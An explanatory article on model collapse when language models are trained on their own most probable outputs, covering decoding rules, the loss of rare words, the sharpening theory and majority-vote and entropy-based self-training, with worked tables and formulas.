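# Model collapse from training on a model's own most probable outputs, and the loss of rare concepts

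## What it means to train a model on its own most probable text

Self-training is the further training of a language model on text it generated. Developers use it when suitable human writing is scarce or expensive, since a model can generate as much text as their computing resources allow. If each model in a series is trained on the output of its predecessor, the quality or variety of the text can decline along the series. Researchers call this decline model collapse, and it often begins with uncommon words, facts and cases. The risk may be greater when the training text consists only of the answers a model rates most probable, because common wording tends to have the highest probability and specialist terms may hardly appear. Whether that happens depends partly on how the model assigns probabilities and how developers use them to generate text.

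### From probabilities to text

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every entry, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. As Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, the output is this whole distribution, and picking a word from it is a separate decision. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

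P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training on a text raises that text's probability. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token in the text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the average loss. Since the probabilities at any position must add up to one, raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others. The change also affects other sentences, because the network represents similar contexts by similar internal vectors. For example, training on a sentence in which "illness" follows a description of a cough tends to make "illness" more probable after other descriptions of coughs.

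Perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, is the exponential of the same loss averaged over that text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Neither loss nor perplexity measures truth. According to Aboulalaâ, a high probability means that a text is typical of the language, not that it is correct.

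To produce text, a developer needs a decoding rule, which turns the model's probabilities into tokens. Suppose a model is given "The scan showed that her cough was a symptom of" and only four words can follow, each a single token. One is "sarcoidosis", a disease in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs. The probabilities in the second column below are invented for illustration, and the remaining columns give the chance, in per cent, that each rule produces each word.

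| Next word | Model's probability (T = 1) | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| illness | 50 | 100 | 68.5 | 37.9 | 62.5 | 52.6 |
| infection | 30 | 0 | 24.7 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 31.6 |
| asthma | 15 | 0 | 6.2 | 20.8 | 0 | 15.8 |
| sarcoidosis | 5 | 0 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the single most probable next token. Here it writes "illness" every time, however often the developer repeats the prompt.

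Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step, extends all of them, and returns the text with the highest total probability it has found. Its output can therefore differ from that of greedy decoding. If the best continuation after "illness" has probability 0.2 and the best one after "infection" has 0.6, the two-token totals are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so beam search ranks the text with "infection" higher.

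Temperature (T) is a setting for drawing tokens at random. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the more probable tokens, a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a temperature above 1 makes them more even.

Truncated sampling removes the least probable tokens, rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1, and then draws from them at random. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few.

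Developers have a good reason to truncate, because a single implausible token can spoil all the text after it. The tail of a distribution is the many words, facts or cases that each have low probability, and Aboulalaâ puts its combined share at a few per cent of a typical next-token distribution. At 3% per token, a passage of 500 tokens is almost certain to include at least one token from the tail. But the tail contains specialist terms such as "sarcoidosis" as well as mistakes, and a rule based only on probability cannot tell them apart.

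Greedy text is also a poor sample of what a model would write. If the most probable token has probability 0.5 at every step, random sampling at T = 1 would reproduce a given 20-token greedy answer about once in a million attempts. No other answer is more probable under these assumptions, but nearly all of the model's probability is on other answers. Of these rules, only sampling at T = 1 without truncation produces text that follows the model's distribution exactly.

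Decoding settings don't alter a model while its parameters stay fixed. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about temperature, which changes how decoding explores the distribution but not what the model has learned. In self-training, however, the output becomes training data, so the settings used to generate it affect the next model's parameters.

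### The self-training loop

The loop starts from a set of prompts. The current model writes one or more answers to each prompt under some decoding rule, a filter may discard part of the output, and the developers train a new model on the rest. The new model then answers the prompts in the next round. Each round of producing text and training the next model on it is called a generation, and the starting model is generation 0.

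Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used a simple setup to train two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on their own output. They cut Wikipedia articles into blocks of 512 tokens and used the first 256 as the prompt. The model generated the other 256, and the next training run computed its loss only on that generated half. They repeated this up to generation 9. Human writing still entered the loop through the prompts. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, removed the human-written prompts in one series of experiments by having a model of 125 million parameters generate text from only a start marker. Most direct experiments on such loops use models of about 100 million to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

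Filtering a model's outputs can add information from outside the model. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 models write many solutions to mathematics and programming problems and kept only those that an automatic check marked correct, so the check supplied the outside information. A filter that ranks answers by the model's own probabilities adds no such information, though it may still pick out the better answers among those the model can already write.

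The effect of a decoding rule in the table above can compound over generations. If a developer repeatedly samples at T = 0.5 and trains a model that reproduces the resulting corpus exactly, the probability of "sarcoidosis" falls from 5% to 0.7% after one generation and to about 0.009% after two. Actual training usually moves a model only part of the way toward its corpus. These figures also apply to only one context. After a prompt that describes the disease in detail, "sarcoidosis" may be the most probable word, and then greedy decoding would write it every time and training would make it more probable. The outcome therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as the decoding rule.

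Writers often conflate three choices about the training loop. One is the number of rounds. Training once on model-written text exposes the model to whatever bias that text contains, and repeating the process lets the bias build on itself. Singh and colleagues found that gains shrank after a couple of rounds even with a reliable check on correctness.

Another choice is what happens to the human data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) separates a "replace" regime, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output, from an "accumulate" regime, in which the data of all earlier rounds stay in the training set. A third regime accumulates the data but trains on a sample of them, to hold down the cost. Developers can also add fresh human text in every generation. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the general mixture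 as

Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) D₀ + λₜ pₜ

where D₀ is the distribution of human text, pₜ is the distribution of the current model's output, and λₜ is the synthetic share in round t. Full replacement is the case λₜ = 1.

Developers must also decide which weights (the model's learned parameters) each generation starts from. Drayson and colleagues restarted from the original pretrained model every time, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. Singh and colleagues did the same, and report much better performance on tasks outside the training set than when they continued from the previous round's model. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), starting from an already fine-tuned model gave on average 96% of the performance of starting from the base model.

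Restarting does better on some measures and worse on others. Le compared the two designs on the same 125-million-parameter model, with 30% fresh human text in each generation. On scientific abstracts, models that inherited their predecessor's weights gave rare words roughly 2.3 times less probability than a comparison series trained wholly on human text, while models that restarted gave them about 1.6 times less. But on a set of 2,000 invented facts that never changed, the inheriting models answered 65% correctly and the restarting ones 19%, because an inheriting model adds what it learns from new text to what its predecessor learned. Results from one design therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

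From here on, self-calibration means one round of self-training meant to realign a modified model, using answers from its unmodified version. The usage comes from *Facilitating large language model Russian adaptation with Learned Embedding Propagation* (2024). Tikhomirov and Chernyshev had the original model answer prompts by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They discarded answers that a larger model graded poorly and trained the version with a new Russian token vocabulary on the rest.

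Other papers use "self-calibration" differently. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), it means matching a model's stated confidence to its own judgement of whether the answer is true, so that it does not claim 90% confidence in an answer its self-check rates at 30%. In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) use it for having a model write the sample texts that guide its own compression. Compression shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely or deleting some of them.

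### What it means to lose a rare word

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions of "model collapse", some of which conflict. Several concern average performance, and another concerns the disappearance of the tail. The difference matters because a model can get worse on rare cases while its average perplexity barely changes. "Losing the tail" can itself mean any of three things.

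Le measures rare-word coverage, the share of a reference list of uncommon words that still appears in a later training corpus. The measure counts distinct words, so one occurrence is enough. Some words disappear by chance even under perfectly faithful sampling. A word with frequency π is absent from a sample of n tokens with probability (1 − π)ⁿ, so a word that makes up one token in 30,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a corpus of 30,000 tokens. Le states that coverage describes the corpus and not the model, which may still produce words the corpus lacks. In one experiment, after ten generations without fresh human text, the corpora of a model restarted from pretrained weights still held 59% of their original rare words, while a calculation from word frequencies alone predicted 33%, probably because the pretrained weights restored words that an earlier corpus had dropped.

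A model can also come to produce a word rarely because the word's probability has fallen in contexts where it fits. Counting words in the output measures this roughly. A more direct test is to measure the probability the model assigns to the rare word in human sentences that contain it, which is how Le obtained the figures for scientific abstracts above.

Losing the concept is more serious. A model that has lost it can no longer recognise a correct statement about sarcoidosis or tell the disease from a similar one. A word's absence from the model's output is poor evidence of this loss. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the models' internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored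 the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 attempts. These models had not been through a self-training loop, and a model may not be able to use a signal that a classifier can read. Still, a word's absence, even over many samples, does not establish that the model has lost the knowledge behind it. Asking a model to choose between given answers is a more direct test of that knowledge than counting word types, which measures only the variety of words in the output.

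### Three views of the loop

The first view is that training on probable text erodes a model's rare knowledge. Xie and Hu describe common patterns becoming overrepresented while rare ones fade, *No Model Required* (2026) gives a similar account of narrowing diversity, and Tikhomirov and Chernyshev suspected that their greedy answers had pushed their model toward generic vocabulary at the expense of specialist concepts. The second view is that such training usefully concentrates a model on its better answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening, because it shifts probability toward answers the model already rates highly. They expect it to help because models often judge answers better than they write them. The third view is that the damage comes from discarding human data or from faulty pipelines, not from model-written text as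 such. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many prominent collapse results assume all earlier data is deleted after each round, although they too regard the loss of rare content as a real threat. The three views differ on whether the decoding rule determines how far vocabulary narrows, and on whether rare words and facts vanish from the model or only from its output. They also differ on whether candidate ranking, which generates several answers to one prompt and keeps those that a scoring rule places highest, protects rare content or removes it faster, and on whether developers should instead favour text to which the model assigns low probability.

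## The case that probable answers crowd out rare words

The view that probable answers crowd out rare words rests on early experiments and several mathematical arguments. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023). Their later paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), divides the process into two stages. A model first loses information about the tail of the distribution (early collapse), and its output later converges to a narrow distribution that has little resemblance to that of human data (late collapse).

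### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 dataset. This lowered its perplexity on the test articles from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, using beam search that kept five partial texts at a time. They trained the next model on these continuations. A model with no error would have reproduced the original articles. When they kept no human text after the first round, later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. *Study reveals serious defects in models trained on their own content*, a news summary, gives a perplexity of 53 for generation 9. When they mixed a random 10% of the original text into every round, perplexity worsened only slightly.

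The team also scored the generated text with the generation-0 model. A growing share of the text was highly probable, which fits the idea that common wording gains ground. But some of the later text was so improbable that the generation-0 model would almost never have written it. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The rare things humans write may therefore become scarcer while improbable errors become more common. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity roughly doubled.

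These results show damage to a small model but don't identify its cause. The team used beam search throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of choosing probable text from the effect of training on any generated text. They also measured average perplexity, not the survival of particular words. Drayson and colleagues later found that models degraded fastest under greedy decoding and beam search. Other researchers kept the original design in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), which uses five-way beam search on WikiText-2 with OPT-125m and the similar-sized GPT-2.

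*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of large-scale training on synthetic text does not necessarily worsen performance on validation data, although textbook-style synthetic text did produce patterns like those in the model-collapse papers.

### Always taking the most probable word

An idealised learner makes the possible causes easier to separate. Suppose that after training, the probability it gives a word in a given context equals the fraction of times that word follows the context in the training corpus. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a simple next-token classifier reaches this result when it minimises the usual loss, provided it treats every context as unrelated to the others. Suppose also that the same contexts come up in every round and that each corpus replaces the one before, although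 *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* argues that adding each new corpus to the earlier ones is more realistic.

If a common term has probability 0.6 in some context and a rare term has 0.4, greedy decoding writes the common term every time. The corpus then contains no instance of the rare term in that context, and the next model gives it probability 0. Generating more text does not help, because every copy is the same. A split of 0.51 to 0.49 has the same result. Greedy decoding can therefore remove a word that isn't in the tail of the distribution.

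The derivation assumes that the learner fits its corpus perfectly. If training moves the model only halfway towards the corpus, the rare term's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2, then to 0.1 and 0.05. A neural network's softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so a real model would still give the term some small probability, but greedy decoding would not select it. Beam search chooses among whole passages in the same way, so it outputs a passage containing the rare term only if that passage has the highest total probability the search finds.

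The rare term disappears from the whole corpus only if the common term ranks first in every context where the two compete.

### Repeated sampling at low temperature

Sampling at a temperature below 1 leaves the rare word some chance in each round, but the bias compounds. If the learner fits a very large corpus exactly, the probability of word w changes from one round to the next as

pₜ₊₁(w) = pₜ(w)^(1/T) / Σᵥ pₜ(v)^(1/T)

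where the sum runs over all words v. The sum is the same for every word in the context, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. If r is the ratio of the rare word's probability to the common word's, each round replaces r by r^(1/T), and after t rounds the ratio is r^(1/Tᵗ). With T = 0.7, a ratio of 0.1 falls to about 0.037 after one round, 0.009 after two and 0.001 after three. A milder setting only delays this. At T = 0.9, ten rounds do about as much as three rounds at 0.7.

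The calculation assumes a corpus so large that chance plays no part, so no word ever disappears completely. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that repeated tempering of this kind concentrates the distribution but leaves the number of possible words unchanged. In a finite corpus, a word that tempering has made rarer can then disappear by chance. If the two words share a context and the rare one starts with 75 occurrences there, its expected count after three rounds at T = 0.7 is about one.

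The result does not depend on throwing old data away. In Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, each new output joins a growing dataset from which nothing is removed, and the model retrains on all of it. The paper proves three results about the long run:

- Below a temperature of 1, the model almost always ends up giving nearly all its probability to a few outputs, and to a single one if it can fit its data perfectly.
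- Above 1, some outputs may vanish and the rest become equally probable, so the original information disappears as well.
- At exactly 1, the distribution drifts by a limited amount, which is smaller when the initial dataset is larger. This holds only if training errors have no systematic direction.

Small regular additions of outside data do not change the outcome, though large enough ones can. The proofs do not establish how many rounds collapse takes, and the paper's update rule implies that it can be very slow. Once low-temperature sampling has almost stopped producing a word, the word's share of the dataset falls only because the dataset grows, so the dataset must double in size for that share to halve. A developer who runs only a few rounds might therefore see little change, even if continuing the process would eventually lead to collapse.

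### Losing words by chance

Sampling at T = 1 without truncation has no bias towards probable words, since the expected share of each word stays the same from round to round. A word can still disappear by chance. For a word of frequency π = 0.00001 and a corpus of n = 100,000 independently drawn tokens, the formula given earlier, (1 − π)ⁿ, gives a probability of about 37% that the word is missing. Real tokens are not independent, and specialist words tend to cluster in a few documents, so a corpus with a limited number of documents is more likely to miss them than the formula predicts.

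Once the idealised learner gives a word probability 0, it can never generate that word again. Shumailov and colleagues use this to argue that, with no human text added, repeated training must eventually leave only one outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability. A word that starts at 1% therefore has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing, even though no step in the process favours common words.

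Seddik and colleagues prove the same result for the words that can follow a fixed context, and also find how fast it happens. They track the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws produce the same word. This is the collision probability, and it reaches 1 when only one word is left. If S₀ is its starting value and each generation draws n samples in that context, its expected value after m generations is

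Sₘ = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵐ (1 − S₀)

Ten generations close about 1% of the gap between the starting value and 1 with 1,000 samples, and about 65% with ten samples. The expected number of generations until only one word remains is between the order of n and the order of n², and the paper's simulations suggest it is closer to n. Because n is the number of samples for one context, not for the whole corpus, the result matters most for rare contexts, such as a description of an uncommon disease that may appear only a handful of times in a corpus of millions of tokens.

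How long a given word lasts depends on how often it occurred at the start. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, derive this for a learner that knows only overall word frequencies. If a word occurs λ times in the original corpus, its count in the first generated corpus varies around λ, and the chance that it is absent is about e^(−λ). Averaging over the possible counts gives e^(−λ(1 − 1/e)) for absence by the second round. Repeating the step gives

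chance of loss by round k ≈ e^(−λgₖ), with g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − e^(−gₖ)

The number gₖ always lies between 1/k and 3/k. The table applies the formula to three starting counts.

| Occurrences in the original corpus | Lost by round 1 | Lost by round 3 | Lost by round 10 | Lost by round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.9% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14% |

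The time it takes to forget a word therefore grows roughly in proportion to its original count. Suresh and colleagues conclude that relatively frequent words may last for a very large number of rounds. But by the same formula, words that occur only once or twice disappear much sooner, and any large corpus contains many of them. In a test on WikiText-2 with a million generated tokens per round, the formula also closely predicted the surviving vocabulary of n-gram models, which choose each word from counts of short word sequences.

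Neural networks don't store words as separate counts, so they may do better than this, as Le's restarted models did. Chance alone is therefore a weak reason to expect a model to lose a specialist term that occurs hundreds of times. It is a stronger reason when a low temperature has first reduced the term to a few occurrences.

### Cutting off the tail

Truncated sampling removes words by design, setting their probability to 0, and the idealised learner then reproduces those zeros. Even a larger corpus would not include these words, because the decoding rule excludes them from every sample. Xie and Hu add that generating very few candidate answers similarly removes rare cases from the next corpus.

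When sampling and training are repeated, top-k sampling removes words only in the first round, because the next model has only k words left in each context and the rule keeps them all. Top-p sampling can remove more words in later rounds. With p = 0.9, it removes up to 10% of the probability, the next model rescales what is left, and the rule then removes up to 10% of that. This stops only when dropping the least probable remaining word would leave less than 0.9. Every remaining word then has a probability above 0.1, so at most nine words can survive in any one context. This again assumes a perfect fit, and a network that generalises from other contexts could give some probability back to the removed words.

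Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, connect a missing tail to a model's accuracy. They rank facts or skills by frequency and assume that the item at rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−β), a pattern common in language. Their simplest learner answers correctly on every item it has seen and fails on all others. If it trains on N examples from a source that contains only the k most common items, its error on human data is, up to constant factors,

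error ≈ N^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1))

More training text shrinks only the first term. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the second term is about 0.03, and the error stops falling after about 30,000 examples. The remaining error comes from the items beyond rank 1,000, which more text from the same source will never contain.

A finite training set has a similar effect even without truncation. A generator that learned from N₀ human examples covers items only down to a rank of about N₀^(1/β). Each generation adds another error term of the same size, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of generations. It can stay small over a few generations if each generator learns from far more text than the final model does.

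Low temperature thins the tail without cutting it off, because it changes the exponent from β to β/T. (The paper's text links this thinning to temperatures above 1, but its formula gives a thinner tail below 1.) The error can still fall toward zero as the data grow, but more slowly. With β = 1.5, halving the error takes about 8 times as many examples of human text, or about 16 times as many examples from a generator at T = 0.75.

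Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on a small transformer that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large divisors are rare in this task, so each one resembles a rare skill. Models trained only on generated examples failed to learn some divisors that models trained on the original data learned. The team also fine-tuned Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, using the 7-billion-parameter version, which is larger than the models in most such experiments. They generated the last 32 tokens of each 128-token sequence at top-p = 0.9 and T = 0.9. The first generated corpus was still useful, but the second was much less so, which agrees with the theory. Because the team applied truncation and a lower temperature together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

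### How context protects rare words

All these derivations either follow the probabilities within a single context or ignore context. But a word that is rare in the language overall may be the most probable one in a particular sentence, as "sarcoidosis" may be after a detailed description of the disease. In that case, greedy decoding picks the word, and it stays in the corpus.

Srivastava gives an identity that expresses this exactly. Take the model's next-word probabilities in many contexts and average them to obtain an overall word distribution. Then

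C(overall) = C(within) − V

C(overall) is the collision probability of the averaged distribution, and C(within) is the mean of the collision probabilities in the separate contexts. V is the variance of each word's probability across contexts, summed over all words. The identity holds exactly, without any assumption about training, because variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean.

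In the invented example below, only "illness" and "sarcoidosis" can follow each of two prompts. In the first case, "illness" has a probability of 0.6 and "sarcoidosis" 0.4 after both prompts. In the second case, the probabilities after the first prompt are the same, but after the second prompt "illness" has 0.4 and "sarcoidosis" 0.6.

| Prompts | Decoding | C(within) | V | C(overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
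| Both favour "illness" | Sampling at T = 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Both favour "illness" | Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each favours a different word | Sampling at T = 1 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Each favours a different word | Greedy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to a given prompt. If "illness" is the most probable answer to both prompts, "sarcoidosis" disappears from the corpus. If each word is the most probable answer to one of the prompts, the two words remain equally common overall.

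The protection can be large in a real model. Srivastava computed the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, at 200 points in four books. At T = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, C(within) was 0.90 and V was 0.88, so two draws from the same context would match about 90% of the time, while draws from two random contexts would match about 2% of the time. A developer who looked only at single contexts would badly underestimate the variety of the model's text.

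The measurement is limited evidence about rare words for two reasons. First, the contexts came from human books and the model was not retrained, so human authors supplied the differences between contexts. In a loop where the model writes its own contexts, they could become more alike, and V would then shrink. Second, the collision probability depends mostly on common words, so a low value does not show that rare words have survived. Srivastava trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on its own untruncated output at T = 1 for nine generations. A sample of 13,000 words then contained 24% fewer distinct words than at the start, yet the overall collision probability had fallen by almost half because the most common words had become less dominant.

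The qualification still changes which words are at risk. A specialist term is often the only word that fits a particular context, while a rare synonym may always be replaceable by a more common word. Greedy training should therefore remove stylistic alternatives more readily than technical vocabulary, as long as the prompts include the technical contexts. If the prompts are all everyday questions, the model might never name an uncommon disease, and the decoding rule could not then preserve the name.

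Defenders of the first view dispute the assumption that contexts are unrelated, because training a neural network on one context also shifts its probabilities in similar ones. Suppose a model initially gives "sarcoidosis" a probability of 0.55 and "illness" 0.45 after a precise description of the disease, and training on vague descriptions of a cough reverses these figures. Greedy decoding will then choose "illness" there too, so the next corpus will contain one fewer context where "sarcoidosis" appears.

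## The case that concentrating on probable answers improves a model

Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly 40% of the time and spreads its other attempts across many different mistakes. It would do better if it always gave its most common answer. Supporters of the second view want to train models to do this, so they consider the resulting shift of probability an improvement, whereas supporters of the first view consider it erosion. Their practical motive is to reduce the cost of human supervision. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out that expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and that human feedback may become less informative as models approach human ability. Training on a model's own preferred answers needs prompts but no human labels.

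### The theory of sharpening

Huang and colleagues accept that self-training without outside feedback adds no information, but argue that it has a computational benefit. Scoring a given answer takes little computation, because it only requires multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Finding the most probable of all possible answers is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model and prompt. A model may therefore assign a good answer a high probability relative to other answers and still rarely produce it. Training can do the search in advance, so that the model later produces the answer in a single attempt.

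The theory starts from a self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. The main self-reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole answer. Huang and colleagues call a new model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the original model's most probable answer with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, for example, the new model must give that answer at least 60% of the time on 95% of prompts. If δ is below 0.5, greedy decoding will find the answer on those prompts, because when a whole answer has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must also have a probability above one half, given the tokens before it.

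This definition does not include correctness. The claim that sharpening helps depends on a separate hypothesis that the answers a model rates as most probable also tend to be the best.

In the simplest algorithm, the developer draws N answers to each prompt at T = 1, keeps the one with the highest probability under the original model, and fine-tunes the model on the kept answers. (An outside judge could rank the candidates instead, and translation developers use a related method when they train a small model on a larger one's best output.)

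The algorithm can only keep an answer that appears among the N samples. If the most probable answer has probability q, the chance that it appears is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With q = 2%, 50 samples include it 64% of the time and 150 samples 95% of the time. With q at one in a million, 50 samples almost never do. Huang and colleagues summarise this requirement in a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1/q

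The number of samples the algorithm needs per prompt grows in proportion to C/ε. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores answers needs a number of samples that grows with C. Because C is an average over prompts, a few difficult prompts can account for most of it. If q is 0.5 on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, C is about 10,000. For long texts, even the most probable answer may have a tiny q, so the paper gives a looser version of the theory in which answers with nearly the highest log-probability also count.

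A second algorithm uses reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. The reward is the answer's log-probability, minus a penalty of strength β that grows as the new model moves further from the original. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. This is the temperature formula applied to whole answers, and β = 1 corresponds to T = 0.5. The two views therefore differ on the effects of nearly the same mathematical operation.

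Huang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on mathematics, logic and science questions. Choosing the most probable of 50 answers beat ordinary sampling at T = 1 for every combination of model and task, and beat greedy decoding for many but not all of them. After fine-tuning on the chosen answers, Phi3.5-Mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters, was 19% more accurate on the MATH benchmark than the original model with greedy decoding. The gain was 12% on a logic test and 2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These are relative increases, and they come from the best checkpoint of each run, which somewhat inflates them.

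The method also failed when a model was poor at a task, because its probabilities were then a poor guide to which answers were right. It sometimes favoured short answers that left out useful reasoning, because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability.

### Majority-vote training

Two solutions can reach the same number in different words, and a ranking by total probability treats them as competitors. Voting on the final answer adds their probabilities together. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this into a training method:

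1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. Solutions that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. A reinforcement-learning update on 32 of the solutions raises the probability of the rewarded ones.
5. The updated model votes again.

Training on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Part of such a gain can come from learning to follow the required format. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that the Qwen2.5-Math models often started near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. But Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, also improved from 48.6% to 63.7%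 on MATH-500.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what one ideal update does. If the majority answer has probability p, its new probability is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β again sets the strength of the penalty. Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor and shrinks all other answers in proportion. Real updates move only part of the way.

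Two invented questions show the consequences. The first asks for the overall change when a price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The model gives the right answer, a fall of 4%, in 40% of attempts and "no change" in 35%. The second asks for the original price of a shirt that costs £80 after a 20% discount. The model answers £96, which is wrong, in 40% of attempts and £100, which is right, in 35%. On both questions, the remaining 25% of attempts are spread over other answers. The table assumes that each round doubles the odds of the majority answer. Its last two columns average over the two questions.

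| Round | Right answer, price change (%) | Right answer, shirt (%) | Correct in one try (%) | Correct at least once in 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 | 37.5 | 99.9 |
| 1 | 57 | 25 | 41 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 73 | 16 | 44 | 97 |
| 4 | 91 | 5 | 48 | 78 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 51 |

After training, the model almost always answers the first question correctly and almost never answers the second correctly. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises voting because it discards every minority answer, regardless of quality.

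Voting over a finite number of samples also adds noise. With 64 samples, £100 would beat £96 by chance in about 30% of first-round votes. More samples reduce this noise, but they also make the wrong majority answer to the shirt question more certain to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates sampling noise from a wrong underlying majority and concludes that the latter generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

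Zuo and colleagues reply that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the vote found the right answer to only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the attempts, so most mistakes differed from the label and rightly received 0. This defence is weaker when many attempts make the same mistake, as on the shirt question, where only the scattered 25% of attempts receive the correct reward. Right answers also receive 0 whenever the label is wrong.

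Training can still make a model more accurate than its original majority vote. On AMC, another competition set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above that of its initial vote. One explanation is that learning carries over between questions. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. Training rarely corrected the answers to the trained problems themselves. In a related test on 25 single problems, training changed whether the greedy answer was correct in only three cases and made the model more certain in the other 22.

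### Entropy minimisation

Another group of methods rewards certainty directly. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The four-word distribution used earlier (50%, 30%, 15% and 5%) has an entropy of 1.65 bits. This falls to 1.17 bits at T = 0.5 and to zero under greedy decoding. Minimising entropy therefore pushes a model in the same direction as lowering the temperature.

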